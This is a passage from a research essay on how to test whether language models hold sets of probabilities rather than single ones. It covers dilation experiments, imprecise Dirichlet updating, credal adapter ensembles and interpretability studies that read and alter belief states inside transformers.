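Bini and colleagues' other results also suggest that the models don't have a credal set. Besides questions about preferences, they asked ten questions about beliefs, on topics such as sample size and base rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers on all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. Across model families, larger and newer models became more rational about beliefs but more human-like in their preferences, which the researchers tentatively attribute in part to training on human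 feedback. A model could thus have ordinary Bayesian beliefs and a learned preference for known urns. But most of the belief questions had answers that follow from known probabilities or elementary statistics, so they were unlikely to reveal a credal set.

### What a null result would mean

If a model buys the heads ticket as readily after both reports as before them, it is behaving like most of Shishkin and Ortoleva's ambiguity-averse subjects (those who preferred the known urn), who didn't change their price after the message.

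Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Subjects had to click on the color that the message named, and it stayed on the screen while they chose between the bet and a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20. Many of the same subjects did react when the ball came from an urn of unknown mix, with 34 percent of the ambiguity-averse subjects raising their price and 17 percent lowering it. Theory makes no general prediction for that case, because the interval can widen, shrink or stay the same depending on how the credal set links the urn to the message. A stronger preference for known urns was also not associated with larger price cuts, once the researchers set aside two subjects with extreme prices. The published version of Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment (2023) reports the same main finding.

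A model's buying after both reports shows only that it didn't combine the generalized Bayes rule with the worst-case rule on this bet. The bets on Y would show whether it treats unknown odds differently from known odds. If it declines both bets on Y, it looks like the ambiguity-averse subjects, and the one-report offers can test whether it is keeping to a plan or ignoring the report.

Wada and Kato's second experiment suggests collecting bets and stated intervals together. This time they prepared a real urn in front of the students, drew two balls from it, and asked for new prices after each draw. Contrary to the theory, the ambiguity-averse students tended to raise their prices. Yet more students reported feeling confused about the bets after the second draw than after the first, so their reports moved toward greater uncertainty even though their prices did not. A model's stated interval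 might likewise widen while its bets stay the same, which would fit a second-order Bayesian who reports a range for the unknown chance but averages over it when betting.

In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) found that messages of this kind did have a significant effect on subjects who were good at Bayesian updating. Their design can't test dilation, and Shishkin and Ortoleva note that subjects in an earlier version reacted similarly when the message's reliability depended on a two-stage lottery with known odds. The finding still suggests that skill matters, so a null result means more if the model has passed the known-chance control, which shows that it can work out what the report implies.

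### Ten trials of a machine

The reasoners also differ in how they learn from repeated trials. Suppose a machine succeeds with a fixed but completely unknown chance, and has succeeded in 8 of 10 independent trials. What is the probability of success on the next trial?

If the credal set contains a distribution for every fixed chance of success, generalized Bayes still gives a range of 0 to 1 after the trials. The results don't change the probability of success that each distribution assigns to the next trial, as with the lamp watched for several days.

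Maximum-likelihood updating gives 0.8. The probability of a particular sequence with 8 successes and 2 failures is p⁸(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.8.

A second-order Bayesian who began with equal weight on every chance now gives success a probability of 9/12, or 0.75. The central 95 percent of the weight lies between about 0.48 and 0.94.

A credal set can start from complete ignorance and still learn if its members are themselves spread over many chances. The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is built this way. Each member acts as if it had already seen s imaginary trials, of which a share t succeeded, and the set includes every t between 0 and 1. After n successes in N trials, a member gives the next success a probability of

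(n + s × t) / (N + s).

Before any trials, this range runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2, it runs from 8/12 to 10/12 after 8 successes in 10 trials. The second-order Bayesian's 0.75 is the value in that range given by t = 1/2.

| Reasoner | After 8 successes in 10 | After 80 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes, every fixed chance | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Maximum likelihood, every fixed chance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
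| Infra-Bayes, every fixed chance, off-event payoff 1 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.796 to 0.801 |
| Second-order Bayesian, own probability | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Second-order Bayesian, 95 percent range for the chance | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.80 |

(With an off-event payoff of 0, the infra-Bayesian rule gives no answer, because the worst case assigns the observed results a probability of 0.)

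Any narrowing rules out generalized Bayes that starts from the set of all fixed chances, but not generalized Bayes itself, since Walley's model applies the same rule to a different set. Maximum likelihood and simple counting are hard to tell apart because both give 0.8, the share of successes. If the prompt limits the machine's chance to between 0.2 and 0.7, maximum likelihood gives 0.7 and counting still gives 0.8. The second-order Bayesian's 0.75 is too close to 0.8 for a single answer to distinguish them, given how much some models' answers vary from run to run.

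Walley's model and the second-order Bayesian are the most important pair here, and one question can't separate them either. About 49 percent of the second-order weight lies between 0.67 and 0.83, so a Bayesian who reports a 50 percent range would give almost the same interval as Walley's model. How fast the intervals narrow is more informative. With ten times as many trials and the same share of successes, Walley's interval narrows by a factor of about 8.5, but the Bayesian's range narrows by a factor of only about 3, whatever its coverage. Changing the share of successes also helps separate them. With 10 successes in 10 trials instead of 8, Walley's interval is 0.83 to 1, as wide as before, but the Bayesian's 95 percent range shrinks from a width of 0.46 to 0.28.

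An experimenter can connect this question to the bets by using the trials to set the range for Y. If Y is success on the machine's next trial and the machine has succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, Walley's model gives Y a probability interval of 0.42 to 0.58. A worst-case reasoner then values the heads ticket at $0.42 after either report, and so declines it at $0.45. After 50 successes in 100 trials, the interval is 0.49 to 0.51, and the same reasoner buys the ticket at that price.

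## Trying the test on predictors whose beliefs are known

Doctors can't rely on a new medical test until someone has tried it on people with and without the disease. No published study appears to have tested dilation this way. The earlier likelihood-ratio calculation assumed how often each kind of reasoner would dilate. An experimenter could measure those rates by running the tile question on systems whose beliefs are known.

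Systems built to hold a set of probability distributions could serve as positive cases. Small networks trained on data from a known random process could serve as negative cases, because Bayes' rule then gives the exact belief that a good predictor should have after each observation. The test's error rates on these systems might not carry over to large commercial models, but if the test failed here, it would not be worth running on those models.

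### A language model with five adapters

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes the closest thing to a positive case. The researchers froze the weights of an ordinary model with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained five adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's output. Each adapter learned from a different random resample of the same data set, and the adapters also differed in size and learning rate. The data don't show which of these choices is right.

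The system answers a question in three steps:

1. Each adapter gives every candidate answer a probability.
2. The credal set contains the five distributions and all their weighted averages. An answer's lower probability is therefore the smallest of its five probabilities, and its upper probability is the largest.
3. The system commits to an answer if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no other answer beats in this way.

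In one example, a passage about Diwali mentions special holiday meals, and the question is what people make for the event. The five adapters' probabilities for "special" as the first word range from 0.029 to 0.938, mainly because two of them give more probability to the capitalized form. The system doesn't commit to a first word because "Special" has an upper probability of 0.847, even though the adapters disagree about spelling rather than about Diwali.

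For open-ended questions, the system therefore writes out several complete answers, groups those that all five adapters classify as having the same meaning, and adds up the probabilities within each group. Each adapter also gives some probability to answers the system never wrote out. The system adds this remainder to the upper probability of every meaning, which makes it slower to commit to an answer.

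On multiple-choice questions, the system committed 73 to 91 percent of the time, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were correct. On a set of open-ended questions about short passages, it committed 31 to 48 percent of the time, but only 4 to 8 percent when the researchers swapped in the wrong passage. The intervals thus respond to missing evidence, as Yang and colleagues found for stated intervals.

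In a dilation test, the experimenter must use the same adapters before and after the report, because adding an adapter can widen an interval but never narrow it. The adapters also share a frozen model, so they can all make the same mistake and produce a narrow interval around it.

### Do the adapters condition correctly?

To run a dilation test, an experimenter would put the witness's report in the prompt and calculate the bounds again. As in the generalized Bayes rule, every distribution receives the same evidence and the system keeps all the results. But the procedure matches that rule only if each adapter follows Bayes' rule, which the adapters' training doesn't guarantee.

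The invented numbers below show how this could go wrong. The coin is fair and independent of Y, so an adapter that conditions correctly gives heads the same probability as Y after "agree", and 1 minus that probability after "disagree".

| Adapter | Probability of Y | Heads after "agree" and "disagree", correct | Heads after "agree" and "disagree", confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.60 |
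| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.30 and 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.55 |
| Interval | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.70 |

The correct and confused adapters produce identical intervals, and both appear to dilate from 0.5. The experimenter can tell them apart by checking each adapter separately. A correct adapter's two answers about heads add up to 1, and the first answer equals its probability of Y. None of the confused adapters passes either check.

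The same adapters can also provide a negative case. Averaging the five correct adapters gives Y a probability of 0.46, and gives heads 0.46 after "agree" and 0.54 after "disagree". That is a single distribution, and it doesn't dilate. (Equal weights remain right after the report because every adapter gave "agree" the same probability.)

This comparison would test the scoring but not the elicitation, because the system's bounds are calculated outside the model rather than reported by it. If the experimenter asked for an interval in words, each adapter would write its own interval without using the credal set. Success therefore wouldn't show that a language model with a credal set inside it would report that set when asked.

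Other systems with built-in intervals are less suited to the test. The system in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) also takes the smallest and largest of several predictions from one frozen model, but these predictions are about features of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. A separate output estimates how much human readers would disagree. Because the system classifies texts, it has no obvious way to answer a question about a coin.

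*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes a language model that predicts a belief function for each token. A belief function can assign probability to a set of possible tokens without dividing it among them. The model then converts this function into an ordinary probability distribution and samples the next token from it, so an experimenter would have to record the belief function before the conversion.

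### What next-token training rewards

Negative cases are easier to build, because the usual way of training a language model rewards a single distribution. After each token, the model incurs a penalty called log loss, equal to −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token is "green" with chance p and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty is

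−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p.

Now suppose p varies between training sequences, with all values from 0 to 1 equally common. Among the sequences that begin with 8 greens in 10, the next token is green 75 percent of the time. Predicting 0.75 gives an average penalty of 0.562, compared with 0.570 for predicting 0.80. A model can't answer "0.67 to 0.83" because the penalty formula needs one number. Training therefore pushes the model toward the second-order Bayesian's average.

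But a good predictor needs to keep track of more than that average. The right prediction is 0.5 both after 5 greens in 10 and after 50 greens in 100. One more green should raise it to 0.538 in the first case but only to 0.505 in the second, so later predictions depend on how much evidence the predictor has seen.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, make the general argument that a perfect predictor has to keep a summary of everything in the sequence that is relevant to what comes next. For data of this kind, that summary also determines the second-order distribution over the unknown chance. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on several such processes. Simple readouts of the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, could recover the mean and spread of the second-order distribution.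 The networks didn't seem to be just memorizing the data, since after ten numbers the readout recovered the tenth exactly but the other nine only roughly.

This still doesn't settle whether a model encodes a second-order distribution or a set. The summary here is two counts, the number of greens and the number of trials, and a network that stores them can work out either the second-order distribution or the interval in Walley's model. Log loss scores only the output, so a network could use a set for most of its computation and average it at the end.

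The argument is also weaker for a finished chatbot, because developers train it further on human feedback and other rewards, some of which may favor answers that give a cautious range.

### Belief states inside small transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed evidence of Bayesian beliefs inside a transformer. The paper used hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state. Together, these probabilities are the observer's belief state.

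One of the processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the tokens, recorded its 64 activations after each sequence, and used linear regression to predict the exact belief state from them. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for sequences left out of the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the predictions collapsed to a point at the center of the triangle.

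Another process has belief states that differ even though they predict the same next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information that is useful only for predicting later tokens.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network uses these beliefs, which the 2024 experiments hadn't tested. They changed the activations along the directions the regression had picked out, then checked whether the predictions changed as the new belief required. Ordinary regression had read the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions barely changed the predictions.

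The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If the directions are uncorrelated, the weight on each is

covariance with the belief / variance of the activations.

A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. In the Mess3 network, one such direction accounted for about 92 percent of the total squared weight. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. Its estimates of the beliefs were less accurate, but changing the activations along its directions mostly worked and cut the mean squared error of the resulting predictions from 0.214 to 0.002.

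Later studies both read and alter a model's beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behavior of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the predictions about 98 percent of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. But the method didn't work for every process they tried.

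*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar representations in six open language models of up to 9 billion parameters, none of which had been trained on the processes. The researchers gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and read the belief states from activations near the end. The best R² for each combination of language model and process ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief state shifted the model's predictions toward those that state implied, while inserting a random one did not.

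The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes. All of these belief states are also single distributions. The studies add support to the guess that a language model contains a single distribution, but none of them looked for a set of distributions.

### Networks that could take the test

The transformers in these studies predict tokens and can't answer questions about intervals. An experimenter could train similar networks on sequences from the tile-and-lamp process, adding a few tokens for stating a range and for accepting or declining a ticket on the tile. The answers in the training data could come from three different reasoners:

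| Source of the training answers | States after either report | Ticket that costs $0.45 and pays $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.5 | Buys |
| Second-order Bayesian that states a 95 percent range | 0.12 to 0.88 | Buys |
| Generalized Bayes with the worst-case rule | 0.1 to 0.9 | Declines |

Varying the lamp's range between sequences would force the networks to calculate the answers. The experimenter could then measure how often networks of the second kind pass the dilation test, and check whether their bets can be used to detect them.

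All three networks would learn by minimizing log loss, even the one that writes and bets like a set-valued reasoner, so we can't tell from the training method alone whether a network's beliefs are imprecise.

Such networks could also fail to dilate because they keep separate beliefs about things that are linked. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes at once. The networks used about 10 dimensions to keep a separate belief about each process, although tracking every combination would have taken 242. Even when the processes were linked, the networks first learned separate beliefs and picked up the links later. In the tile question, the tile and the lamp are independent until the report links them. A network that kept its beliefs about them separate would lose the link and leave the tile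 at 0.5, whether or not it held a set of probabilities.

### What an internal finding would have to show

No published study appears to have looked for the endpoints of a probability interval inside a language model, so the following is a proposal. To show that a model holds a set of probabilities in the most demanding sense, a researcher would need to read both endpoints from its activations, show that they move as a stated updating rule predicts, and show that changing them changes the model's answers and bets.

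The researcher should read the interval's endpoints from the model's activations when the model is about to do something other than state an interval, such as decide on a bet. Just before a model writes "0.3 to 0.8", its activations must encode those numbers, whether or not they reflect its beliefs. The same reading should fail on an untrained network of the same design. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes this comparison in its tests of internal states.

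The researcher also has to rule out a second-order distribution, because its mean and spread could be enough to calculate both endpoints. A machine's ten trials help distinguish the two. If all 10 are successes instead of 8, the Bayesian's 95 percent range narrows, but Walley's interval stays the same width. A readout fitted on other histories should follow one of these patterns. If it can be fitted equally well to both, the activations may contain only the counts.

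For the updating step, the tile question with a lamp chance of 0.2 to 0.7 gives exact predictions for both endpoints after each report. The ferry question can then distinguish generalized Bayes from maximum likelihood updating.

Changing the endpoints is the most informative step, because it can distinguish reasoners that state the same interval. Suppose the lamp's chance is between 0.1 and 0.9, the inspector has reported "match", and the model can pay $0.045 for a ticket that pays $0.10 if the tile landed glazed side up. According to the prompt, the ticket would not have been on sale after "differ". The researcher then changes the activations so that the endpoints for the tile become 0.48 and 0.52.

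| Reasoner | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set, worst-case rule | Declines | Buys |
| Second-order Bayesian, averages | Buys | Buys |
| Second-order, dislikes variation | Buys | Buys |

Only the reasoner with a credal set changes its decision. The small ticket matters because a second-order reasoner who dislikes variation might also decline a $1 ticket before the change.

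Changing one endpoint without disturbing the other may be difficult. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model numbers drawn from a normal distribution and found that its activations for different means lay along a curve. When they moved the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700, the model's predictions also became more spread out along the way. Moving them along the curve largely avoided this extra spread. A researcher who used the straight-line method to raise a lower probability might therefore accidentally move the upper one too and misread the result.

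A negative result would be hard to interpret. In the 2024 work by Shai and colleagues, the belief states for one process appeared only when all the network's layers were taken together. Balcells and colleagues found that when they altered beliefs in early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction. A researcher could therefore miss a set by looking in only one layer, or could alter the set, see no effect because the model rebuilt it from the prompt, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Trying the whole procedure first on the networks trained to give known answers would show how often these errors happen.
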